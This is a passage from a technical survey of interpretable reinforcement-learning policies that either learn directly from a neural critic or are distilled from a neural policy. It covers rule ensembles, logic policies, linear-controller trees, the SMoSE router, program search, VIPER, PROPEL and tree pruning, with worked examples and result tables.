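This earlier system makes the value function readable instead of the policy. It has no neural critic. Each action has an ensemble that predicts its Q-value, and the program takes the action with the highest prediction. With ten rules per action, the average returns over ten runs were:

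| Task | Rules | Table of Q-values | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 | −150.4 |
| Cliff walk | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 | −101.3 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | −64.1 |
| Blackjack | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 squares | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 squares | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | −58.1 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 squares | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −91.6 |

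The rules did about as well as the table of Q-values on six of the seven tasks, but clearly worse on Taxi, where the program has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Yang and colleagues attribute the Taxi result to the fixed number of rules. The rules also beat PPO on the grid tasks, probably mainly because PPO was poorly tuned, since its return was −58 on a task where a simple table scores 36.

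More rules did not always help. On mountain car, Yang and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 rules per action. Ten rules per action gave the highest return, but 50 reached the goal most often.

Their blackjack rules show why the sum matters to a reader. One rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking if the player has at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 from it if the dealer shows at least 9 and the player has at most 20. Both rules apply when the player has 20 and the dealer shows 9. A reader can't predict the program's action from either rule alone, because it depends on all the matching rules for sticking and for taking another card.

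### Rules trained by a critic's advantages

Boosting needs only a gradient for each data point, and an actor-critic method can supply one, as it does in DTPO.

In the DTPO example, four cart-pole states have pole angles of −3°, −1°, 1° and 3°, and their gradients for the push-right score are −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. The standard boosting score is 0.71 for the condition "angle above 0°", 0.5 for "angle above 2°" and 0.29 for "angle above −2°". Boosting picks the highest-scoring condition, "angle above 0°", and gives it a positive weight, which makes a push to the right more likely when the pole leans right.

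Refitting the weights is harder than in regression because the policy objective, unlike a squared error, may have no optimum. If an action had a negative advantage, the objective keeps growing as the action's probability approaches zero, so a complete refit would send the weights toward infinity. This kind of actor needs a limit on each update, such as taking only a few small gradient steps or penalizing large weights.

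The 2026 paper reports that its rule-based actor matches or exceeds representative reinforcement-learning methods, including symbolic ones, on seven tasks. The 2025 abstract makes nearly the same claim for the Q-value version, even though that version did poorly on Taxi. The 2026 paper's overall claim is therefore weak evidence that the neural critic removed such failures.

### Logic rules proposed by a neural agent

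In a game with several enemies, keys and doors, a rule about "any enemy close to the player" is more useful than a separate rule for each enemy's coordinates. Logic programs can express such a rule because their variables can stand for any object.

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduces NUDGE, a system that learns policies made of logical rules. In a game where the player needs a key, one example rule is to go right if the player does not have the key and the key is to the player's right. The policy can contain several rules for the same action, each giving a different reason for it.

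NUDGE computes an action in three stages. First, an object detector turns the image into facts with probabilities, such as a 0.9 probability that the player has no key and a 0.8 probability that the key is to the right. Some facts come from small functions with a plain meaning, such as one that computes whether two objects are "close by" from the distance between them.

The system then applies the rules to these uncertain facts with a smooth version of logical deduction. One simple version multiplies the probabilities of a rule's conditions. In the example, the rule for going right would then hold to a degree of 0.72.

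Last, NUDGE combines the values of the rules for each action into a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The score is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so two rules for going right with values of 0.72 and 0.1 give a score close to 0.72. If the scores for left, jump and idle are all 0, a plain softmax then gives going right a probability of 0.41. Even if a rule for going right held with certainty, the probability would be only 0.48. The rules therefore show which action is most likely, but the program will often take a different one unless it always picks the action with the highest score.

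All three stages are differentiable, so a critic's advantages can train the weights of the rules. But the system first needs a list of candidate rules. Earlier work generated every rule that fitted a template, and the number of these rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. With 20 optional conditions, there are more than a million combinations for each action.

Delfosse and colleagues reduce the search with the help of a neural policy that has already learned the task. The search starts from very general rules and adds one randomly chosen condition at a time. It scores each rule R by how well a policy containing only that rule agrees with the neural policy πθ over a set of states X:

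$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R,X)}\sum_{s\in X} \pi_\theta(s)\cdot\pi_R(s).$$

The dot multiplies the two probabilities for each action and adds the results. If the neural policy goes right with probability 0.8 and jumps with probability 0.2, a rule that always goes right scores 0.8 in that state, and a rule that always jumps scores 0.2. Dividing by N stops very simple rules from scoring highly just because they are simple. The search keeps the best rules and refines them.

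Training then picks a fixed number of rules, M, from the candidates. Each of the M places has one adjustable weight for every candidate, and a softmax over these weights makes the choice smooth. A version of PPO that Delfosse and colleagues call "logic actor – neural critic" starts the weights at random values and adjusts them to increase the return. Before anyone reads the result, each place should have nearly all its weight on one rule. If a place gives 0.6 to one rule and 0.4 to another, printing only the first leaves out much of the policy, just as hardening a soft tree does.

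NUDGE is therefore partly distillation, because the neural policy influences which rules are available. The critic influences how much weight those rules get. A good rule for a strategy that the neural policy doesn't use will have a low score and may never get to the stage where the critic influences its weight.

Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on two Atari games and three games of their own design that require reasoning about objects. They claim in the abstract that it outperforms purely neural agents, but in the introduction only that it can compete with them. Games designed around relations between objects favour a policy written in terms of relations. A reader can check how the policy uses the facts it receives about objects, but not always how the object detector produced them, because the detector can be opaque.

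*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) avoids a separate search for rules by introducing a differentiable model that deep actor-critic algorithms can train end to end. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a standard way of writing logic as a list of alternatives, each joining several conditions with "and".

Logic is less convenient when an action is a quantity, such as the torque of a motor. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes purely symbolic systems as hard to scale and to apply to continuous settings, and instead uses symbolic structure to help train a neural agent. Its team includes two of the researchers behind NUDGE. Small linear controllers are a more natural readable policy for continuous control, and they can also use more of the information in a neural critic.

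### The gradient through Q

The ordinary policy gradient relies on trying random actions. When actions are continuous and the critic estimates Q, training can instead use the critic to estimate how a small change in the action would affect the return.

Suppose the policy always takes the action μ(s), with adjustable parameters θ. The value of a state is then V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)). Changing θ affects this value in two ways. It changes the action taken now, and it changes the actions taken later, which affect the value of the next state s′. The gradient is therefore

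$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \nabla_\theta \mu(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(s)} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta V(s')\big].$$

The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \mu(s_t)\,\nabla_a Q(s_t,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(s_t)}\Big].$$

This is the deterministic policy gradient. The factor ∇Q is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, and ∇μ measures how the action changes with each parameter. Most algorithms leave out γᵗ and average over stored states, including states that older policies visited.

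As an example, take a version of cart-pole in which the program chooses a force a, and let the policy be

$$a = k_1 \times \text{angle} + k_2 \times \text{angular velocity}.$$

With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, the force is 2 in a state with an angle of 2 and an angular velocity of 0.5. Suppose the critic's estimate of the return there is Q = 50 − 2(a − 3)², which is highest at a force of a = 3. Its slope at a = 2 is +4, so a slightly larger force would raise the estimate. The force changes by 2 for each unit of k₁ and by 0.5 for each unit of k₂, and multiplying these by the slope gives the gradient (8, 2). A step of 0.01 times the gradient gives k₁ = 1.08 and k₂ = 0.02. The force rises to 2.17, and the estimated return rises from 48 to 48.6.

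For a linear controller, ∇μ is just the measurements. All the difficult information is in the critic's slope, which has only one number for each motor, however large the critic is. This lets the critic be complex while the policy stays readable.

The gradient can also be much less noisy than one based on random actions. If a policy draws its force from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ordinary policy gradient estimates the slope of Q from the product

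$$\hat{A}\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 0.1 and random variation of about 10 in the estimated advantage, a single move gives a slope estimate with a standard deviation of about 100. The true slope in the example is 4, so reducing the noise to the size of the slope would take about 625 moves, whereas the critic provides a slope for every state directly.

However, the slope has to be right, and a network can predict returns well on average but still have the wrong slope between the actions it was trained on. A policy with few parameters is probably somewhat protected from this, because it can't change its action in one small region to exploit a local error without changing its actions elsewhere.

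The same lack of freedom can prevent useful changes. Suppose increasing k₁ would improve the action in one state and worsen it equally in another. The two gradients cancel, and neither action improves. Using different controllers in different states solves this problem, and a tree is one readable way to assign them.

### Trees with linear controllers in the leaves

Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCT), by Paleja and colleagues, combine yes-or-no tests with small linear controllers in the leaves. The controllers are sparse, meaning each uses only a few measurements. According to Vincze and colleagues, the method starts with a fuzzy tree and makes its nodes and leaves crisp in a differentiable way, so gradient descent can train the tree directly.

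The gradient through Q works well with this design. It adjusts the controller in the leaf that a state reaches, exactly as in the example above. The tree's tests have no derivative, but they can be trained with a straight-through gradient like SYMPOL's.

Suppose a tree tests whether the angular velocity is above 0. If it is, the force is 3 × angle; otherwise, it is 1 × angle. The state from the example has an angular velocity of 0.5, so it gets a force of 6, although the critic's estimate is highest at 3. The slope of Q at 6 is −12, so a smaller force would raise the estimate. The other leaf gives a force of 2, so the artificial gradient raises the threshold. If the threshold rises above 0.5, the state moves to the other leaf and the estimated return improves from 32 to 48.

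This can also go wrong, because a slope describes only small changes and moving to another leaf may change the action a lot. If the other leaf gave a force of −10, the estimated return there would be −288. The artificial gradient would still raise the threshold, and by four times as much, because the difference between the leaves is four times as large. Training can recover by adjusting the leaves or lowering the threshold again, but a good critic alone does not make the tests easy to learn.

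### A router and eight controllers

SMoSE, by Vincze and colleagues, uses a router instead of a tree to choose among eight linear controllers. The router is also linear. It scores each controller from the current state, and the controller with the highest score sets the action alone.

Vincze and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses the gradient through Q and also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The critic is SAC's standard neural network. Each controller adds random noise to its actions during training but not in test runs. The router applies a softmax before it picks the highest score, so an update can change all of the router's weights, not only those for the chosen controller.

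A router of this kind tends to collapse. A controller that it often picks gets more training and becomes an even better choice, while the others learn little. SMoSE therefore adds penalties for uneven use. One takes the standard deviation of the controllers' use, divides it by the mean, squares the result and halves it. With two controllers used 90% and 10% of the time, this penalty would be ½ × (40/50)², or 0.32, and with equal use it would be 0. The penalty may keep all eight controllers in use even if three would be enough, which would give people more to read.

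The experiments used six tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten training runs of a million steps and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. In four tasks, a robot learns to move forward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target, and in Swimmer, a chain of segments moves through a fluid. The small network in the table has about as many parameters as SMoSE uses for one decision, and the large one has about 70,000 to 77,000. Both networks were trained with SAC.

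| Task | SMoSE parameters per decision (total) | SMoSE | Small network | Large network | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 360 (1,872) | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,358 | 1,090 |
| Hopper | 168 (672) | 2,816 | 3,076 | 2,636 | 1,150 |
| Ant | 672 (3,808) | 3,245 | 4,163 | 5,255 | 1,210 |
| Half-Cheetah | 360 (1,872) | 7,310 | 7,214 | 11,810 | 6,389 |
| Reacher | 144 (480) | −5.5 | −4.8 | −3.8 | −58.5 |
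| Swimmer | 108 (360) | 45 | 59 | 69 | 280 |

SMoSE came close to the large network on Walker2d and slightly exceeded it on Hopper, but was far behind on Ant and Half-Cheetah. Three of the ten Ant runs ended well below the rest. The small network did better than SMoSE on four of the six tasks, so some of SMoSE's shortfall comes from the policy's form rather than its size.

The reported parameter counts seem to include weights that only set the noise. Hopper has 11 measurements and three motors, so a router with a constant for each score takes 8 × 12 = 96 parameters, and each controller takes 3 × 12 = 36. The totals match only if each controller has a second set of 36 parameters for the noise. Without those, the policy that runs after training has 384 parameters and uses 132 of them for any one decision.

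The last column gives the better return from two methods that evolve programs or formulas. Vincze and colleagues read these returns off published plots. SMoSE scores well above both methods on five tasks. On Swimmer, the evolved policies scored 280, while SMoSE and the SAC networks scored between 45 and 72. The training algorithm may therefore limit performance on Swimmer more than the restriction to readable controllers does.

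Vincze and colleagues also report higher returns than the example-state policies of Akrour and colleagues, but this comparison is unreliable because Akrour and colleagues trained their walking robots in a different simulator, PyBullet, so the returns are not on the same scale. The comparison also lists identical returns for Ant and Half-Cheetah, which looks like a copying error.

### Working out one decision by hand

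The Reacher policy depends mainly on four numbers: the target's coordinates x and y, and the differences Δx and Δy between the fingertip's coordinates and the target's. Suppose x = 0.1, y = −0.1, Δx = 0.05 and Δy = 0.1. Vincze and colleagues give an approximate score for each controller, and in this state the two highest are

- controller 8: −2.6y + 10.3Δy = 1.29;
- controller 2: −3.5y + 8.3Δy = 1.18.

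Controller 8 wins. Its torques are about 3.6x − 2.2Δx = 0.25 for the first joint and 4.4Δy = 0.44 for the second.

The approximate formulas may pick the wrong controller here, because they leave out small weights and the two scores are so close that the missing terms could change their order. Controller 2 would apply torques of about −0.90 and −0.47, which turn both joints the other way. Because only one controller acts at a time, a tiny change in the state can reverse the movement. Readers need the full weights to predict the action when the scores are this close.

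Vincze and colleagues train a small decision tree for each controller after the policy is trained, to make the router easier to read. Each tree predicts whether the router will pick that controller. The router still makes the choice, so the trees are an explanation that may be wrong in places.

Several of the Reacher controllers partly push the fingertip away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that one of these builds momentum that other controllers then use. This explanation is plausible but based on interpreting the weights. Changing or removing that controller would test it more directly.

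### Formulas and programs

A formula can express relationships that a linear controller can't, such as a force that depends on the sine of an angle. If the formula is differentiable, the gradient through Q can tune its constants, just as it tunes k₁ and k₂. Choosing between a sine, a product and a square is again a discrete problem.

One solution is to learn a neural policy and a formula side by side, as in *S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A neural network produces a numerical policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a symbolic regressor produces a policy as a formula. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For example, if a network pushes right with probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88 at angles of −2°, 0° and 2°, the logarithms of the odds (log-odds) are about −2, 0 and 2. A regressor could summarise all three as "the log-odds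 equal the angle in degrees".

S-REINFORCE is a borderline case of combining a neural value function with a human-readable policy. It is named after REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which uses observed returns and needs no critic. Its formula also relies on a neural policy for much of the learning.

A critic has a larger role in *Human-readable Programs As Actors Of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-moderated Evolution*, which learns a program as the policy. The method builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions that trains two critics. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines candidate programs, using an objective function based on TD3's critics. The program develops during training instead of being copied from a finished neural policy.

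With a critic, an algorithm can evaluate a candidate program p by running it on recorded states and averaging Q(s, p(s)), without any new episodes. This can save a great deal of time, since Maes and colleagues had to run whole episodes to evaluate each formula. In the cart-pole state used above, a program that applies a force of 2 scores 48, and one that applies a force of 4.5 scores 45.5. Scoring programs this way doesn't require a gradient, so they can contain any operators or yes-or-no tests.

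Searching over many programs also makes the critic's errors more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and the critic's average score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring candidate will typically look about 16 points better than it is. The critic's estimates also assume that the program chooses one action and the current policy chooses the rest, so they may be a poor guide to a very different program. Running the few highest-scoring candidates for real episodes is a sensible check, and takes far fewer episodes than testing all of them.

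## Should the readable policy be learned directly or copied from a neural one?

Trees, rule sets and programs all have parts without a useful derivative, so training them directly against a critic takes a special method for each form. Distillation, which means copying a trained network, avoids this problem because a standard algorithm can fit the readable policy to the network's actions. A neural value function can still help by showing which actions are most important to copy.

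### VIPER

The simplest way to copy is to run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to the record. But the tree won't match the network exactly, so it will sometimes reach states the record doesn't cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the data so far.

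DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state a weight based on the network's Q-values:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The star means that the network chooses the later actions. Suppose a task has two actions. In a state where their Q-values are 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. In a state where they are 10 and 0, it is 10. Each round of VIPER has four steps:

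1. Run the latest tree for several episodes. The first round runs the network instead.
2. Label every state reached with the network's action and add it to the record.
3. Draw a new dataset from the record, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this dataset with CART.

If 900 recorded states each have a weight of 0.1 and 100 each have a weight of 10, the heavier states make up about 92% of the new dataset. CART therefore uses most of its splits where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

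With two actions, the weight equals the value lost by choosing the wrong action. With more than two, it can overstate that loss. If the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, even for a tree that only confuses the first two actions and so loses 0.1.

A network trained by policy gradient has no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of the network's action probabilities instead. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a weight of 4.6, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.2. The weight measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which may differ from how much the return depends on the choice.

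VIPER's weights made its trees much smaller than DAgger's. On the video game Pong, with seven measurements as input instead of the image, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a version of cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score.

On a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189 but had 9,757 nodes. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software can verify, and software can handle far larger trees than a person can. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats deep VIPER trees as explicit but not interpretable, because people can't carry out the computations. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's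 trees, though smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### Searching for a program near the network

A program has no equivalent of CART that can fit it quickly. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a local search called neurally directed program search (NDPS). The designer first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. The search then looks among programs similar to the current one for the program e with the smallest distance from the network's actions:

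$$d(e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e(h) - e_{\mathcal N}(h)\rVert.$$

e_N is the network, and each h is a history of sensor readings. The search lists short program templates and tunes their constants by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. As in DAgger, it regularly runs the current program, labels the new histories with the network's actions, and adds them to the set. It stops when the return no longer improves.

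Verma and colleagues tested NDPS in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. One program for the accelerator is

$$3.97\,(g - \text{rpm}) + 0.01 \sum (g - \text{rpm}) + 48.79\,(\text{previous rpm} - \text{rpm}),$$

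where rpm is the scaled engine speed. The target g is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed has been 0.40 for the last five readings and the car is centred, the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.16. Off-centre, it is 0. The program therefore speeds up when the car is centred.

The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. "None" means a twelve-hour search found no program that could complete the race.

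| | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without "if" statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without the network | 2:07 | None |
| No labels for newly visited states | None | None |
| No sketch | None | None |

The network's guidance halved the lap time on the easier track and was essential on the harder one. But the search depended just as much on the designer's sketch, so the programs contain much human knowledge about driving. The "if" statements made little difference. The programs were slower than the network, especially on Aalborg.

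On easier tasks, copying a neural policy into a program can lose very little performance. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs for swinging up a pendulum that perform almost as well as the neural policies they copy.

### Alternating between improving and copying

NDPS and VIPER copy a network that has finished learning. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed PROPEL, which goes back and forth between a network and a program. In each round, it adds a small neural correction f to the current program π:

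$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s).$$

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses a neural critic and the gradient through Q, trains f while the program π stays fixed. PROPEL then finds the program that best copies the combined policy h and uses it as the next π. Verma and colleagues call this second step a projection because it moves the policy back into the allowed class.

Suppose a cart-pole program sets the force to k × angle, with k = 1. At angles of 2 and 1, it applies forces of 2 and 1, and the neural correction changes these to 2.5 and 0.9. Fitting k to the corrected forces by least squares gives k = 1.18, so the new program applies forces of 2.36 and 1.18. It keeps most of the first improvement, but it raises the second force, which the correction had lowered.

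Verma and colleagues prove that such errors need not build up from round to round. After N rounds, the average shortfall from the best program is of the order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N} + \varepsilon_{\text{fit}}} + \beta,$$

where σ measures the noise in the gradient, ε_fit the error in the projection and β the gradient's bias. The proof assumes that the expected cost is a convex function of the policy, so that it has no poor local optimum. Few control tasks are likely to satisfy this, so the experiments are better evidence.

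The experiments used five TORCS tracks with 25 runs each. The table shows the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. An entry of "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed. NDPS produced the copied programs, and VIPER produced the copied trees.

| Track | Neural policy | Copied program | PROPEL program | Copied tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
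| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 84 (24%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 88 (28%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 111 (40%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | Crash (68%) | Crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | Crash (68%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | Crash (92%) | Crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | Crash (92%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL's policies were faster than the copied ones on every track and crashed much less often. The copied policies crashed exactly as often as the networks, which suggests they inherited the networks' failures.

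However, PROPEL had the advantage of starting from a hand-written PID controller that was slow, at 244 to 403 seconds a lap, but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a DDPG network instead, it also failed on several tracks. The experiment therefore shows that a safe starting program helps a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the alternation adds by itself.

PROPEL is between copying and direct learning. Its program copies a neural policy, but each new neural policy starts from the current program. DTPO alternates in a similar way.

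### Fitting a formula during training

S-REINFORCE also trains a network and a readable policy together, but it has no critic. Dutta, Wang and colleagues describe its cart-pole schedule in *Interpretable Policy Extraction with Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*. The network trains for 2,000 episodes, and from episode 400 a genetic algorithm fits a formula to the network's action probabilities every ten episodes. Fitting the formula only periodically saves time because searching for formulas takes a lot of computation.

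In the middle part of training, the formula chooses the actions in every tenth episode. Because the network didn't choose these actions, its update multiplies each term by the network's probability for the action divided by the formula's. This correction is called importance sampling. If the network's probability is 0.6 and the formula's is 0.5, the term is multiplied by 1.2.

The return on cart-pole was 196 out of 200, compared with 184 for plain REINFORCE. The best formula gives one of the two pushes, evidently the one to the right, a probability of

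$$0.51 + 2 \times \text{angle} + 0.78 \times \text{angular velocity},$$

with the angle in radians. At an angle of 3° and an angular velocity of 0.2, this is 0.77. At an angular velocity of 1, it is about 1.4, so the formula needs a cap before it can serve as a probability.

The other results are weaker. On lunar lander, S-REINFORCE scored −275 and REINFORCE −295, both very poor. In a task that designs molecules, the formulas are hardly readable because they nest cosines of numbered state variables inside one another. Dutta and colleagues appear to report returns for the whole training procedure instead of for the formula running alone, so it is unclear how much return is lost when the formula replaces the network.

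### How copying errors build up

Akrour and colleagues argue that a simple policy can't copy a complex one perfectly, and that the differences compound over an episode. They rely on a result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits. Over T steps, its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

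$$T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound has one factor of T because each step is a chance to make a mistake, and another because one mistake can spoil all the later steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 for an episode of 100 steps and 1,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps. The second bound guarantees nothing, since the total cost of a 1,000-step episode can't exceed 1,000.

The bound describes the worst case, but losses can grow this way. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing after it. With the same error rate, it loses about 5 of a possible 100 in the short episode and about 368 of a possible 1,000 in the long one.

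Training on the learner's own states weakens the compounding. The reason is an identity that Bastani and colleagues also use:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big].$$

Here J is the expected return without discounting, π* is the network and π is the tree. Each term is the return lost when the tree chooses one action and the network chooses the rest. Adding these losses over the states the tree visits gives the difference in return between the network and the tree.

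If no single mistake adds more than u to the total loss, that loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in states the tree reaches. With u = 2, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the loss is at most 2. Ross and colleagues point out that u is small when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. But if one mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, as when the pole falls in cart-pole, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again. VIPER's weights help in such tasks because they focus the tree on the states where such mistakes are possible.

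More recent theory gives a stronger guarantee for plain copying, but it offers little reassurance about readable policies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with a suitable training loss, the error bound grows only linearly with episode length when the expert is deterministic and the same policy is used at every step. The main analysis assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert, and a tree with 16 leaves can rarely reproduce a network exactly.

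*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) addresses the case where the learner can't match the expert everywhere. The learner must then make some mistakes, and it has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the mismatch as the probability that the best available policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Even small error rates add up by this measure. If a tree has an independent 0.1% chance of departing from the network at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps.

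Collecting better data can't remove this mismatch. In DAgger's guarantee, ε depends on the best policy in the learner's class, and ε may be well above zero for a small tree.

### When a small policy needs a different strategy

Akrour and colleagues also argue that a simple policy may need a different strategy from a network's, such as crawling where the network runs. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task for their theory that shows how this can happen. In a version with numbers filled in, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with nine cells on each side and a limit of 30 steps. A door in the eighth cell to the left leads to a reward of 30. The right-hand end gives a reward of 29.5, and the left-hand end is a dead end with no reward. Trying to open a door where there is none ends the episode with no reward.

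The network walks left for eight steps and opens the door. If the readable policy is a tree with a single leaf, it must take the same action everywhere. The record contains eight moves to the left and one opened door, so the closest copy always goes left. It walks past the door and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right gets 29.5, although its action differs from the network's in almost every cell.

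VIPER's weights don't help here. In every cell on the network's route, some action loses the whole 30, so all the weights are equal. The network's Q-values do contain the necessary information. They show that going right loses nothing until the last step, because the network could still turn back in time, and that the last step loses only 0.5. VIPER discards this information because its weights use the worst action instead of the one the tree would take.

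The strongest reason to learn directly is that a critic trained on the tree's own episodes would estimate 29.5 for always going right and 0 for always going left. However, Akrour and colleagues offer crawling and running only as an illustration, and their main experiments include no copied policies. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also notes that copied trees perform poorly when they approximate the expert badly.

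Learning the readable policy directly can produce the best small policy, as Akrour and colleagues say, but on the pendulum task DTPO usually failed to find it.

### Copying is often easier to train

When a tree copies a neural policy, its label for each state is the action the network takes there. These labels stay fixed as the tree improves, whereas a critic's advantages change with every new policy. One network can also supply labels for trees of many sizes without further reinforcement learning.

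On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a version of fitted Q iteration that has a neural critic and a tree policy. After 200,000 episodes, the directly trained tree scored 104 out of 200. VIPER scored 200 with far fewer episodes, even counting those used to train its network. But this was an early direct method, and newer ones such as SYMPOL and DTPO score close to the maximum on the version of cart-pole used to test them.

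Akrour has since worked on copying as well, as a co-author of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Pruning a copied tree

A copied tree that is too large to read can be a starting point for a smaller one. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic copied ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and then compared three ways of cutting them down. Two of these look only at the tree's depth or at how mixed the actions are at each node. The third, which did best on most tasks, uses the return as a check:

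1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Measure the return of the smaller tree. If the return has fallen too far, restore the batch, split it in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, and repeat.

On cart-pole, the last step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing performance. The table shows part of the process on continuous-action lunar lander, where the network scored 262.

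| Leaves | Return (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 ± 96 |
| 654 | 219 ± 126 |
| 126 | 164 ± 150 |
| 116 | 138 ± 164 |
| 32 | 206 ± 91 |
| 29 | 185 ± 131 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the large tree's return with 3% of its leaves. It also did better than the trees with 116 and 126 leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that overfit the data. Noise may also contribute, because returns vary so much between episodes. Picking the best tree from many noisy tests tends to overstate its performance.

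Removing the least visited nodes first could delete a branch that handles a rare emergency early on, and the check on the return won't prevent this unless the emergency occurs in the test episodes. Ringer and Tokic did not have people read the trees, and they acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability.

### Where each approach has done better

Neither approach is consistently better in the direct comparisons. VIPER outperformed DTPO on most of Vos and Verwer's tasks, but SYMPOL did about as well as or better than distilled trees on the control tasks.

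The table gives a looser comparison across more tasks. It compares Ringer and Tokic's copied trees, before pruning, with SYMPOL's trees and SMoSE's eight linear controllers, which were both trained directly.

| Task | Network copied | Copied tree | Directly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 | 500 (SYMPOL) |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 | −80 (SYMPOL) |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 | −323 (SYMPOL) |
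| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 | −57 (SYMPOL) |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 45 (SMoSE) |
| Half-Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 7,310 (SMoSE) |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | 4,224 (SMoSE) |

The studies used different training budgets and possibly different versions of the tasks. The copied trees could also have up to 1,024 leaves, while SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes. Because of these differences, only large differences between their results are informative.

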